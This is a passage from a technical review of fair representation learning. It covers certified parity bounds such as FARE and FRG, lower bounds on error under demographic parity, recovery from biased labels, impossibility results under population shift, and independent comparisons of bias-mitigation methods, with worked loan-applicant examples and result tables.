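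The bound is exact only if the owner knows the distribution of the original features, but in practice the owner estimates it. If the owner of the income data estimates group 1's mean as $40,000 when it is $42,000, the calculated bound is still zero, but group 1's representations centre on 0.2, and a vendor who approves everyone above 0.1 has a gap of 8 points. Balunović and colleagues prove that the true bound can exceed the calculated one by at most the combined errors in the two estimated distributions, measured by total variation, but acknowledge that these errors are often intractable to compute.

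They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, Heritage Health, law school records and Communities and Crime, after dropping uninformative features to make the densities easier to estimate. On Adult, the calculated upper bound on any adversary's accuracy was 61.12%, equivalent to a parity gap of about 22 points. An adversary they trained reached 59.56%, equivalent to a gap of about 19 points. The method predicted income with 84.43% accuracy, compared with 86.09% for LAFTR, but a larger network could recover sex from LAFTR's representations with 84.58% accuracy.

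On Heritage Health, the method reduced a classifier's parity gap from 39 to 8 points and lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points. On Communities and Crime, where label and group are closely related, lowering the largest possible gap from 100 to 23 points reduced accuracy much more, from 85% to 69%.

The calculated bounds seem to have held for real data in all these tests, but the evidence for this is that trained adversaries stayed below them. The owner therefore relies on adversaries again, this time to check the density estimates. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could create a framework for estimating the densities, but warn that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored.

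### FARE and finitely many representations

FARE avoids density estimation by allowing Z only a limited number of values. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into groups called leaves, and everyone in a leaf gets the same Z. The tree uses only X, so the owner does not need to know a new person's group. When choosing how to split the data, the tree minimises the average over leaves of:

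(1 − γ) · G(Y) + γ · (0.5 − G(A))

G is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in the leaf with a value of 1. It is 0 when everyone in the leaf has the same value and 0.5 when the leaf is evenly mixed. Training therefore favours leaves whose members have similar labels but come from both groups, and γ sets the weight given to mixing the groups.

An auditor can read the resulting tree. Jovanović and colleagues trained a six-leaf tree on US census data, and one leaf held all graduates aged 25 or over who worked in science, business or management.

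With a finite number of leaves, a vendor's rule is just a choice of which leaves to approve, perhaps with some randomness. The best adversary names the over-represented group in each leaf. Let wᵢ be the share of all people who are in leaf i, qᵢ(a) the share of that leaf's members who belong to group a, and q(a) the group's share of the population. The best adversary's balanced accuracy is:

S = Σ wᵢ · max(qᵢ(0) / 2q(0), qᵢ(1) / 2q(1)), summed over the leaves i

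No vendor's parity gap can exceed 2S − 1. The owner can estimate each proportion in the formula by counting, and standard statistical methods give a confidence limit for each. Jovanović and colleagues exclude Zemel and colleagues' random prototypes from their definition of a restricted encoder, but the counting argument would also work for these prototypes, since it needs only finitely many values and an independent sample.

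Take a tree with two leaves, P and Q. The owner has trained it on 20,000 people, half from each group, and then applies it to 10,000 others:

| Leaf | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2,750 | 2,250 |
| Q | 2,250 | 2,750 |

A vendor can approve everyone, nobody, only P or only Q. The first two rules have no parity gap, and the other two have a gap of 10 points in this sample. To get an upper limit on the gap in the whole population with 95% confidence, the owner divides the 5% chance of error among three steps, for which Jovanović and colleagues use 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%.

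The first step bounds each group's share of the population. Given 20,000 training records, each group's true share is at least 49.0%, so 1/(2q(a)) is at most 1.020. The second step bounds the groups' shares within each leaf. Group 0 makes up 55% of the 5,000 people in leaf P, with an upper confidence limit of 56.6%, and the same figures apply to group 1 in leaf Q. Each leaf's term in the formula is therefore at most 1.020 × 0.566 = 0.578.

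In the third step, the owner uses another set of people to average these terms over the leaves, then adds a margin for uncertainty about the leaves' sizes. The margin is proportional to the difference between the largest and smallest terms. Here the terms are equal, so the margin is zero and S is at most 0.578. The certificate is 2 × 0.578 − 1, or 15.6 points. With only 400 training records and 200 other records in the same proportions, the certificate would be about 55 points.

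Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on census records from California, with over 165,000 people in the training set. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Always predicting the more common label would be 64% accurate. Each cell gives accuracy, then the observed parity gap of a vendor's model and the certificate, both in percentage points.

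| Maximum number of leaves | Fairness-focused settings | Balanced settings | Accuracy-focused settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% / 0.1 / 2.8 | 78.6% / 2.9 / 6.7 | 78.6% / 8.1 / 13.8 |
| 8 | 77.3% / 0.7 / 4.1 | 80.0% / 5.7 / 11.3 | 80.2% / 8.0 / 16.3 |
| 50 | 77.7% / 0.4 / 8.2 | 80.5% / 4.9 / 19.1 | 81.2% / 5.8 / 30.3 |

More leaves preserve more information but put fewer people in each leaf, which makes the certificates looser. With fairness-focused settings, going from 3 to 8 leaves raises accuracy by 3.8 points and the certificate by only 1.3. Going from 8 to 50 adds 0.4 points of accuracy but doubles the certificate. A certificate exceeds the observed gap partly because of sampling error and partly because it also covers vendors who want to discriminate.

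To test how unfair such vendors' classifiers could be, Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more on one Heritage Health representation, half for accuracy and half for unfairness. The original vendor's model had an accuracy of 79.3% and a parity gap between age groups of 26.2 points. Some of the new models had larger gaps, including some trained only for accuracy, but all stayed below the certified bound of 39.1 points.

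They also reused Heritage Health representations to predict five types of medical condition. The table shows the highest accuracy each method achieved with an observed gap of at most 20 points.

| Condition | FARE certificate, points | FARE | Mutual information (Gupta) | Normalising flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 73 | 79.3% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| Neurological | 72 | 73.2% | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| Joints | 55 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
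| Metabolic | 48 | 69.8% | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Miscellaneous | 48 | 67.4% | 70.5% | 73.0% |

FARE's accuracy was broadly comparable, but its certified limits were much larger than the observed gaps. A certified limit of 73 points gives little protection against a hostile vendor. For three of the five conditions, FARE could lower the certified limit to 12 points. On the metabolic task, doing so reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 66.1%.

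FARE's counting procedure works with any encoder that has a finite number of outputs. But when Jovanović and colleagues grouped people with k-means clustering, which ignores fairness, instead of the fair tree, both the observed gaps and the certificates were far worse.

### What a certificate assumes

A certificate's main assumption is that future people come from the same distribution as the people the owner counted. If one lender's applicants are mostly young and another's are mostly retired, a certificate based on the first lender's records does not cover the second. A certificate can also stop applying as a population changes over time. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015, and its results were somewhat worse on data from 2016. The confidence limits also require the records to be independent of one another, and the recorded groups must be correct.

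The certificate applies only if the vendor uses nothing except Z. If a lender adds the applicant's postcode to a certified representation, the combination may reveal the group. An owner who sells representations would therefore need a contract or technical controls to stop vendors from matching them with other data.

A 95% confidence level means that if many owners each collected data and calculated a certificate, no more than about one in twenty would publish a limit that was too low. It does not mean that 95% of vendors will be fair. When a limit is too low, the representation could allow a larger gap, and any vendor who used it might produce one.

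This confidence also assumes that the owner chose a single encoder before seeing the counts. If the owner calculates certificates for 50 encoders and publishes the lowest, that certificate is low partly by chance, and each one would need a stricter confidence level to compensate.

Like LAFTR's bound, a certificate covers every prediction task only if it is for parity. For equal opportunity, the owner has to count only people with a positive label, and for equalised odds, the owner has to count people with each label separately. Both require the labels for the vendor's task.

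### Letting the owner set the limit

FARE calculates a certificate after training, so an owner who needs a gap of at most 8 points has to try different settings until one qualifies. With FRG, Luo and colleagues' method, the owner first chooses a limit ε on the parity gap and an acceptable probability δ that the representation will exceed it. The method then returns either a representation that passes a test or the message "No Solution Found".

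It sets aside a tenth of the training data for the test. On the rest, it trains an encoder similar to the variational fair autoencoder's, but adds the constraint that the encoder should be likely to pass. It then trains a separate adversary to predict people's groups from the representation. For the test, it pairs people from group 0 with people from group 1 in the reserved data and calculates a confidence interval for the average difference in the adversary's outputs. The encoder passes only if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

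The adversary can learn by maximising the covariance between its guesses and the group, because Luo and colleagues prove that:

parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A)

Under the rule that approves all northerners, an eighth of the applicants are both approved and in group 1. If approval and group were independent, that share would be a quarter, so the covariance is −0.125. Dividing it by the variance of A, which is 0.25, gives −0.5, the 50-point gap.

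The test has to allow for chance. Suppose it uses 1,000 pairs and the adversary guesses "group 1" for about half of each group. At 90% confidence, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, so an encoder passes an 8-point limit only if the observed gap is at most 4.3 points. If it fails, the owner can't try another encoder on the same reserved data, because one would eventually pass by luck. To reduce the risk of failure, training targets a stricter limit than the test requires.

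Luo and colleagues tested FRG with δ at 10% on three datasets. The sensitive attribute was sex in Adult and Heritage Health, with limits between 4 and 16 points, and marital status (five categories) in Californian income data, with limits between 16 and 48 points. They trained every method on 20 different samples. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, even when the vendor tried to predict the sensitive attribute, and returned a representation in at least 90%.

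Several other methods, including LAFTR and that of Gupta and colleagues, exceeded the limit more often. FARE generally stayed within it, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limit, and its predictions tended to be less accurate than FRG's. But 20 runs are too few to measure a failure rate precisely, since a method that fails 20% of the time would still fail at most twice in about one in five sets of 20 runs.

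Very strict limits can leave little useful information. On Adult, with a limit of 3.5 points and 99% confidence, the method found no solution unless the training stage multiplied its safety margin by at least 1.75. At factors of 1.75 and 2, it usually or always found one, but the AUC for predicting income was only 0.59. At 2.25 and above, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

FRG's guarantee also assumes that the adversary is the best possible one, an assumption FARE does not need. Luo and colleagues approximate the best adversary with a trained neural network. Using reserved data protects against overfitting and sampling error, but not against a vendor with a better model. This assumption may partly explain why FRG's certificates are tighter than FARE's, which cover every possible rule.

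Luo and colleagues tried to remove the assumption by replacing the adversary with an upper bound on mutual information and applying Gupta and colleagues' theorem. On Adult, with a limit of 20 points and 90% confidence, the theorem required the mutual information to be below 0.0044 nats. The method met the limit, but it pushed the observed gap almost to zero and predicted income relatively poorly, so Luo and colleagues judged it impractical.

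## What parity costs and what no representation can guarantee

Luo and colleagues found that a very strict limit on the parity gap could leave a representation with almost no information about income. Parity makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable whenever the groups' base rates differ, whichever method the data owner uses. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower limit on that loss in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

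### A lower bound on error

Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' base rates, and let e₀ and e₁ be their error rates, meaning the share of each group whose decision differs from the recorded label. If the decisions satisfy demographic parity, then:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The proof is short. Suppose a lender approves a share q of a group in which a share p has positive labels. If q is larger than p, at least q − p of the group must be wrong approvals. If q is smaller, at least p − q must be wrong refusals. Either way, the group's error rate is at least |p − q|. Under parity, q is the same for both groups, so:

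e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The last step holds because going from p₀ to p₁ by way of q can't be shorter than going directly. If the groups' approval rates differ by a gap Δ, the same argument gives:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − Δ

The bound doesn't depend on the features, the model or the encoder, so it also applies to every vendor who uses a fair representation. If the base rates differ by 20 points and a certificate limits the parity gap to 5 points, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 15 points.

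The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes. If one group makes up 1% of the population, overall error can stay low while that group's error is high. Zhao and Gordon also point out that, under exact parity, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates.

They tested the bound on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000, a difference in base rates of 0.197. They trained a neural network to predict income and an adversary to guess sex from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the adversary's weight. The last column below is the difference in base rates minus the parity gap.

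| Weight on adversary | Overall error | Sum of groups' error rates | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Zhao and Gordon see these results as confirming their theory, since error rises as the parity gap falls. But most of that rise is largely unrelated to the bound. Raising the weight to 5 removes over four-fifths of the parity gap and adds only 0.9 points to overall error. Raising it from 5 to 50 adds another 3.5 points, although the parity gap hardly changes and the bound rises by only 0.004. Adversarial training probably causes the extra error at the highest weight by removing useful information along with information about sex.

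A model whose errors are well above the bound can also become both fairer and more accurate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites research that achieved this by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in existing data. It defines fairness in terms of differences in error rates, and reducing these differences need not conflict with accuracy even when base rates differ.

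### Using the group and hiding it

For the 400 loan applicants, the base rates are 60% and 40%, so under parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%. Since the groups are the same size, overall error must be at least 10%. A lender who could predict every recorded decision would reach this bound by refusing 20 of group 0's approved applicants and approving 20 of group 1's refused ones.

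A lender who knows only region and group will make many more errors. The rule that approves every northerner and no southerner is wrong for 30% of each group and leaves a parity gap of 50 points. Refusing a northerner is wrong 70% of the time and approving one is wrong 30%, so each switch from approval to refusal adds 0.4 expected errors. Approving a southerner instead of refusing one adds the same amount. Closing the gap therefore adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the sum of the two groups' error rates, which rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the overall error is 40%.

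Parity does not determine which group has the extra errors. The lender can refuse a third of group 0's northerners and approve a third of group 1's southerners, which gives both groups a 50% approval rate and a 40% error rate. Or it can leave group 0's decisions unchanged and approve two-thirds of group 1's southerners. Both approval rates are then 75%, but the error rate is 30% for group 0 and 50% for group 1.

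If nobody may use group membership, northerners and southerners must have the same chance of approval, so the error rises to 50%. The table shows the lowest possible overall error when some parity gap is allowed.

| Largest parity gap allowed | Zhao and Gordon's bound | Decision may use group and region | Decision may use only region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 points | 0% | 36% | 42% |
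| 10 points | 5% | 38% | 46% |
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Knowing the group is valuable because it lets the lender prefer northerners within each group while keeping the groups' approval rates equal. If the lender doesn't know the group, any preference for northerners also favours group 0.

However, the lender doesn't need to know the group. In Johndrow and Lum's random repair, the data owner uses the group to make the repair, and the lender sees only a repaired region. This also gives an expected error of 40%, and no method that achieves parity can do better here. Hiding the attribute from the lender therefore doesn't reduce accuracy in this example, but forbidding the owner to use it reduces accuracy by 10 percentage points.

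Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) characterise the exact minimum error under parity in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*. Their result covers any number of groups and outcomes, when decisions may use the group and may be random. The minimum comes from solving a Wasserstein barycentre problem, which means finding the one distribution that several others can be turned into with the least total movement. Here, that distribution is the mix of decisions that every group must receive, and movement is measured by the number of errors. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) finds that a barycentre problem also describes the best predictor that may not use the group.

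An owner of real data has to estimate each type of person's chance of approval. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses estimated probabilities, called soft labels, to calculate approval rates and true positive rates at different cut-offs for each group, and traces the best achievable trade-off from them. This would give the owner a much more realistic target than the lower bound.

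### When the recorded labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the recorded labels as correct. But if the labels are biased, as arrest records may be, some apparent errors are correct decisions. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes work by Wick and colleagues, who argue that measured accuracy is biased when the test labels are as biased as the training labels. When they simulated fair labels for the test data, fairness and accuracy improved together.

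Blum and Stangl (2019) proved a formal version of this argument in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume that the best possible rule approves the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate η in both, so the groups' true base rates are equal. They also assume that the advantaged group's records are accurate, but that some people in the disadvantaged group are missing from the records and some of the remaining people with positive labels are marked negative.

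In a hypothetical example, 1,200 people apply for a job, 800 from group 0 and 400 from group 1. The best rule approves half of each group and is wrong 20% of the time. The recorded labels miss half of the suitable people in group 1.

| Group and best rule's decision | Applicants | Truly suitable | Recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, approve | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Group 0, refuse | 400 | 80 | 80 |
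| Group 1, approve | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Group 1, refuse | 200 | 40 | 20 |

Even among group 1's best candidates, only 40% have a positive recorded label. An unconstrained model with access to group membership therefore rejects everyone in group 1. Its predictions differ from 260 of the recorded labels (21.7%), but they are actually wrong for 360 people (30%).

Now suppose the model must satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded data. The best rule satisfies it, because it approves 80% of the people recorded as suitable in each group (320 of 400 in group 0 and 80 of 100 in group 1). The mislabelling removes positive labels at random, so it doesn't change this percentage. A model that refused everyone in group 1 would also have to refuse everyone in group 0, and would disagree with 500 labels. The best rule disagrees with only 300, fewer than any other rule that satisfies the constraint, so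 the model learns it.

Equal opportunity raises the error from 21.7% to 25% when measured against the recorded labels, but lowers it from 30% to 20% when measured against the true labels.

For the general result, let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and let β₊ and β₋ be the chances that its truly positive and truly negative members appear in the data. Let ν be the chance that a positive member who does appear has a negative label. With unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the best rule if:

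(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that refusing everyone looks worse than the best rule on the biased data, and the second ensures the same for approving everyone. Both hold however severe the bias is, as long as the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population, η is below 25%, some of the group's members with each true label appear in the data, and some positive labels remain. The advantaged group has to be large enough for its accurate records to outweigh the bias.

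Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, confirm that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that the conditions still suffice when the best rule's error rate varies from person to person but never exceeds η.

The result is less favourable to demographic parity. If the best rule approves half of each group, but half of group 1's suitable people are missing from the data, the rule approves only a third of those who remain in group 1 (taking η as zero). Requiring parity on the biased data therefore excludes the best rule. Blum and Stangl also consider parity inadequate against mislabelling, but this seems too strong. In the example of the 1,200 applicants, nobody is missing, the best rule approves half of each group, and it has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that satisfies parity.

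Sharma and Deshpande give exact conditions for recovery under parity. By these conditions, recovery also succeeds in the case with missing people, so the approval rates seem to be those of the full population, which an owner with only biased data cannot measure.

The main difficulty with the argument is that the owner must already know something about the bias. The 1,200 records would look the same if every label were correct and group 1 really had fewer suitable applicants. In that case, the unconstrained model's true error would be 21.7%, and requiring equal opportunity would raise it to 25%. The data therefore do not show whether the constraint corrects an injustice or causes avoidable errors.

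Reweighing needs even more precise knowledge. Blum and Stangl consider increasing the weight of group 1's positive labels until its base rate matches group 0's. This works against missing positives or mislabelling alone, but it can fail when the two occur together. Suppose a quarter of each group is truly suitable, and group 1 has 800 members. Half of its 200 suitable people are wrongly labelled negative, and 400 of its 600 unsuitable people are missing from the data. The data then contain 400 people from group 1, of whom 100 have a positive label. Group 1's base rate is already a quarter, the same as group 0's, so reweighing changes nothing despite the wrong labels.

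The assumption of equal true base rates is sometimes reasonable. Blum and Stangl cite evidence that some alleged crimes occur at similar rates across groups despite very different arrest rates. But they accept that the assumption may not be realistic everywhere, and Sharma and Deshpande say that their own simple models of bias can't accurately represent historical and cultural biases. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) offers a way to test the theory by injecting known bias into data whose labels the researcher treats as correct. Such tests can show whether a method works under a particular bias, but data owners still need outside evidence that their own data have that bias.

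### New populations and new tasks

Even with perfect labels, a representation that is fair for one population may be unfair for another. Certificates rest on the assumption that future people will resemble those the owner counted. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that some such assumption is necessary.

Suppose an encoder gives each person the value P or Q, and the owner checks it in one city before a lender uses it in another.

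| City and group | Value P | Value Q |
|---|---|---|
| First city, group 0 | 50% | 50% |
| First city, group 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Second city, group 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Second city, group 1 | 30% | 70% |

In the first city, the value carries no information about the group, so every vendor's decisions satisfy parity. The second city has the same encoder but a different population. There, a lender who accepts everyone with a P approves 80% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, a gap of 50 points.

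In general, any rule that approves some people and refuses others gives opposite decisions to at least one pair of people from different groups. If the rule gives both answers within one group, anyone in the other group can be paired with someone in the first who gets the opposite answer. If it gives only one answer within each group, the two answers must differ, so any pair from different groups will do. In a population made up equally of people like these two, the parity gap is 100 points. A representation therefore can't guarantee parity in every population if it permits any rule other than approving everyone or refusing everyone.

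This proof uses a worst-case population, and real populations rarely differ so much. The parity gap can grow by at most the sum of the changes in the two groups' distributions, measured by total variation. In the example, the change is 0.3 for group 0 and 0.2 for group 1, which accounts for the whole 50-point gap. An owner with good reason to think that neither distribution would change by more than 0.02 could expect a gap of at most 4 points in the second city. So the theorem rules out an unconditional guarantee but allows one that assumes a stated limit on the shift.

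Lechner and colleagues give university admissions as a practical example, since applicants differ between universities, programmes and years. Less convincingly, they argue that parity is affected when the ratio between the groups changes, as it does between a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. They define parity by comparing the approval rates within each group, so a change in the groups' sizes alone does not affect it. For parity to change, the kinds of people within each group would have to change too.

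A guarantee of equalised odds can fail on a new task even if the population stays the same. Suppose one vendor wants to predict loan repayment and another wants to predict insurance claims. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the groups' base rates differ for at least one task, no representation can both allow perfect predictions for the two tasks and guarantee equalised odds for both under any rule a vendor might use.

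To see why, divide each group into four types according to whether they repay and whether they claim. A representation that allows perfect predictions lets the first vendor approve exactly the people who will claim. For this rule to satisfy equalised odds, the share of claimants among repayers must be the same in both groups, and so must the share among defaulters. By the same reasoning, the second vendor could select exactly the people who will repay, so the share of repayers must be the same in both groups among claimants and among non-claimants. Together, these conditions fix the proportions of all four types, so the groups must have equal base rates for both tasks. (The argument has an exception when the tasks are exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default.)

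Earlier papers reported success with fair representations because the designers of those representations had data from the population they tested on and, for equalised odds, labels for the task. Lechner and colleagues call it basically futile to seek a representation that is fair for every use. They are right about strict guarantees, but Madras and colleagues' encoder did reduce unfairness on most of the ten medical tasks they tried.

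### What can still be guaranteed

If parity necessarily increases errors, an owner may at least want the errors to fall equally on both groups. This is called accuracy parity. Zhao and Gordon prove that:

|e₀ − e₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + d + m

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lowest possible error rates in the two groups, d is the total variation distance between the groups' representations, and m measures how often the groups' best decision rules disagree. A fair representation makes d small. If the labels are also predictable and the same rule is best for both groups, the groups' error rates must be close.

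The theorem is less helpful with noisy labels. For the 400 applicants, n₀ and n₁ are both 0.3, the distance for region is 0.5, and the best rules for the two groups agree, so the limit on the difference in error rates is 1.1. This rules nothing out, because error rates can never differ by more than 1, and under the region rule they don't differ at all. On Adult, the strongest adversary reduced the parity gap from 18.9 to 2.8 points, but the difference in error rates only fell from 11.5 to 11.2 points. Zhao and Gordon attribute this small change to noise and to differences between the best rules for men and women.

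Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, aim for equalised odds, as LAFTR can, by hiding the group only among people with the same label. They use a separate adversary for each label. If the group is completely hidden in this way, any classifier has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups, and its parity gap is:

|p₀ − p₁| · |t − f|

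Since |t − f| can't exceed 1, the parity gap is never larger than the difference in base rates. For the 400 applicants, the gap is at most 20 points, compared with 50 under the region rule. Perfect predictions, whose parity gap is exactly the difference in base rates, become possible again.

Equalised odds can still reduce accuracy substantially when the features predict the label poorly. For the 400 applicants, Hardt and colleagues' post-processing finds the most accurate solution that satisfies equalised odds, which has an error of about 39% and a parity gap of about 4 points. Exact parity has an error of 40%, so the choice between the two definitions makes little difference to accuracy here.

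Zhao and colleagues also want the groups to have equal error rates. Under equalised odds, the gap in error rates between groups equals the difference in their base rates multiplied by the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. They therefore train the predictor to minimise the sum of these two rates, which keeps both low and so limits the difference between them.

On COMPAS, where 47% of people have a positive label, this method lost less accuracy than the other fair representations in the comparison. On Adult, it was the only one to bring the groups' error rates close together, while the others left a difference of about 12 points. But its total error was much higher. Only a quarter of people in Adult have a high income, and the training objective gives them as much weight as the other three-quarters. The method also needs labels for the vendor's task, so it does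 not help an owner who doesn't know what that task will be.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, address this case. They call a representation α-fair if the total variation distance between the groups is at most α. It is β-discriminative for a task if the distance between people with positive and negative labels is at least 1 − β, so a small β means that the representation predicts the label well. They prove that seven measures of unfairness, including the parity gap and the differences in true and false positive rates, are all at most:

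C · max(α, β)

The constant C depends on the measure, the base rates and the groups' sizes. The owner doesn't need to know the task in advance, but the guarantee is useful only for tasks that the representation predicts well. If a representation hides the group completely and determines the label exactly, its distribution among people with the same label must also be the same in both groups, and all seven measures are zero.

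When base rates differ, α and β can't both be zero. Shen and colleagues derive a trade-off between them, but it is quite weak. For the 400 applicants, it allows at most 98% accuracy in predicting the label from a representation that hides the group completely, while Zhao and Gordon's bound already allows at most 90%.

In an experiment on Adult, Shen and colleagues trained an encoder without income labels. They rewarded it for preserving the original features and penalised differences between men and women, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy. They then trained new networks to predict sex and income. The table compares their fairest encoder with one trained only to preserve the features.

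| Measure | Features only | Fair encoder | Guarantee for fair encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, sex | 84.6% | 57.3% | – |
| Balanced accuracy, income | 81.1% | 68.1% | – |
| Parity gap, points | 17.7 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| True positive rate gap, points | 9.6 | 3.8 | 100 |
| False positive rate gap, points | 10.8 | 1.0 | 52.6 |

All three gaps fell substantially, although the encoder never saw an income label. The guarantees were much weaker. Because the representation no longer predicted income well, the limit on the true positive rate gap was 100 points, which rules nothing out. The other limits could be too low, because they rely on a trained attacker.

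Shen and colleagues argue that weak guarantees matter less for hard-to-predict tasks, since people are unlikely to use inaccurate predictions. This seems optimistic, because US courts use risk scores for reoffending even though the ordinary model of re-arrest in Yang and colleagues' tests was right for only 62% of people. The guarantees also assume that the population does not change, so they would not protect applicants in the second city.

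## How the methods compare in independent tests

Where a guarantee is weak or missing, a data owner has to rely on experiments. Most of the experiments described so far were run by the methods' own inventors, who chose the datasets, the settings and any methods to compare against. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, found that 50 of 114 publications on pre-processing methods (44%) made no comparison with any other method of reducing bias. The share was 36% for in-processing and 31% for post-processing.

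### What the toolkits make easy to test

Independent tests mostly use methods for which free code already exists, so the same few are tested repeatedly. IBM's open-source library AIF360 offers reweighing, the disparate impact remover, the prototype method and the optimised transformation, along with several in-processing and post-processing methods. Fairlearn, another open-source library, offers the prototype method and correlation removal, a linear adjustment of the features. None of the comparisons below includes the certified encoders FARE or FRG, and only one includes LAFTR.

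AIF360's code also limits the questions that researchers ask. *Where to Intervene?* considers only two groups and two labels, partly because AIF360's methods are built for that case. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests the optimised transformation on only six of its eight tasks, because AIF360 does not support it for the other two datasets. AIF360's code for the prototype method omits the random draw, so a poor result from it isn't evidence against the version with the draw.

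### A comparison of 17 methods

Chen and colleagues tested 17 variants of 12 methods, ten of them from AIF360. They used seven types of model and repeated every test on 50 random splits of the data. The table shows each method's average rank among the 17, where 1 is best. The adversarial method is by Zhang and colleagues. Its adversary receives only the model's decisions, so the method produces no representation that an owner could publish.

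| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Average odds difference | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Disparate impact remover | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Optimised transformation | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Prototypes | 14 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Adversary on decisions | 5 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| Equalised odds post-processing | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Prototypes improved fairness significantly in 71% of cases, more than any other method, but they also reduced prediction quality the most. Their ranks resemble those of a model that gives everyone the same prediction. On the Adult dataset, such a model has no gap between men and women in positive decisions, true positive rates or false positive rates. But if it always predicts a low income, it is wrong for 31% of men and 11% of women, so the error rates differ by 20 percentage points.

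Chen and colleagues used a baseline called Fairea to separate real improvement from this kind of collapse. Fairea replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common label, which reduces unfairness by making the model worse. Any useful method should do better than that. Suppose we take the rule that approves northerners among the 400 loan applicants and turn a random half of its decisions into refusals. The parity gap falls from 50 points to 25, and agreement with the records falls from 70% to 60%. The optimised transformation in the earlier example, which moves 25 people in each group between regions, leaves the same gap but keeps agreement at 65%, so it beats the baseline.

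Reweighing did best on this test. In 77% of runs it either beat the baseline or improved fairness and performance together, but in 12% it made both worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that it does well because it doesn't change features or labels and so adds no noise. Across all 17 methods, fairness improved significantly in only 46% of cases.

The optimised transformation did much worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than its middling ranks elsewhere. Its AUC was 0.52 on COMPAS and 0.42 on German Credit, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for a model trained on unedited data. The transformation's scores were near or below chance, so the edited data had become useless for prediction. Calmon and colleagues reported a much smaller loss on COMPAS, so the later test most likely had a problem with its code or settings.

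### Fairness edits on privacy-protected data

*Where to Intervene?* examines a case where pre-processing might seem especially convenient. A data owner who can't release real records publishes synthetic ones instead, and can edit them for fairness first. The synthetic records satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what is published. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is called the privacy budget. This factor is about 1.05 when ε = 0.05, which is strong protection, but about 485 million when ε = 20, so the formal guarantee then means very little. Editing the synthetic records doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the edit doesn't use the original records.

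The benchmark's main generator, AIM, counts how often values occur together in small sets of columns, adds noise to the counts, and draws new records from a distribution that fits them. The study compares models trained on real and synthetic data, each with and without a fairness method, and tests them all on real people's records. It covers 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20 and three types of model, with 20 random seeds for each combination.

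| Dataset | Records | Label | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47,621 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS | 5,050 | Reoffending within two years | Race |
| Census income, Utah | 16,337 | Income above $38,000 | Sex |
| BiasOnDemand | 30,000 | Simulated | Simulated |

Three of the eight fairness methods are reweighing, the disparate impact remover and prototypes. Two others constrain the model during training, and the remaining three adjust its outputs. Those three include Hardt and colleagues' equalised odds method and reject option classification, which changes decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group.

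The first set of results compares models trained on synthetic data with and without a fairness method, across 20,998 matched pairs.

| Gap between groups in | Average change, points | Pairs in which the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive decisions | −8.8 | 74.4% |
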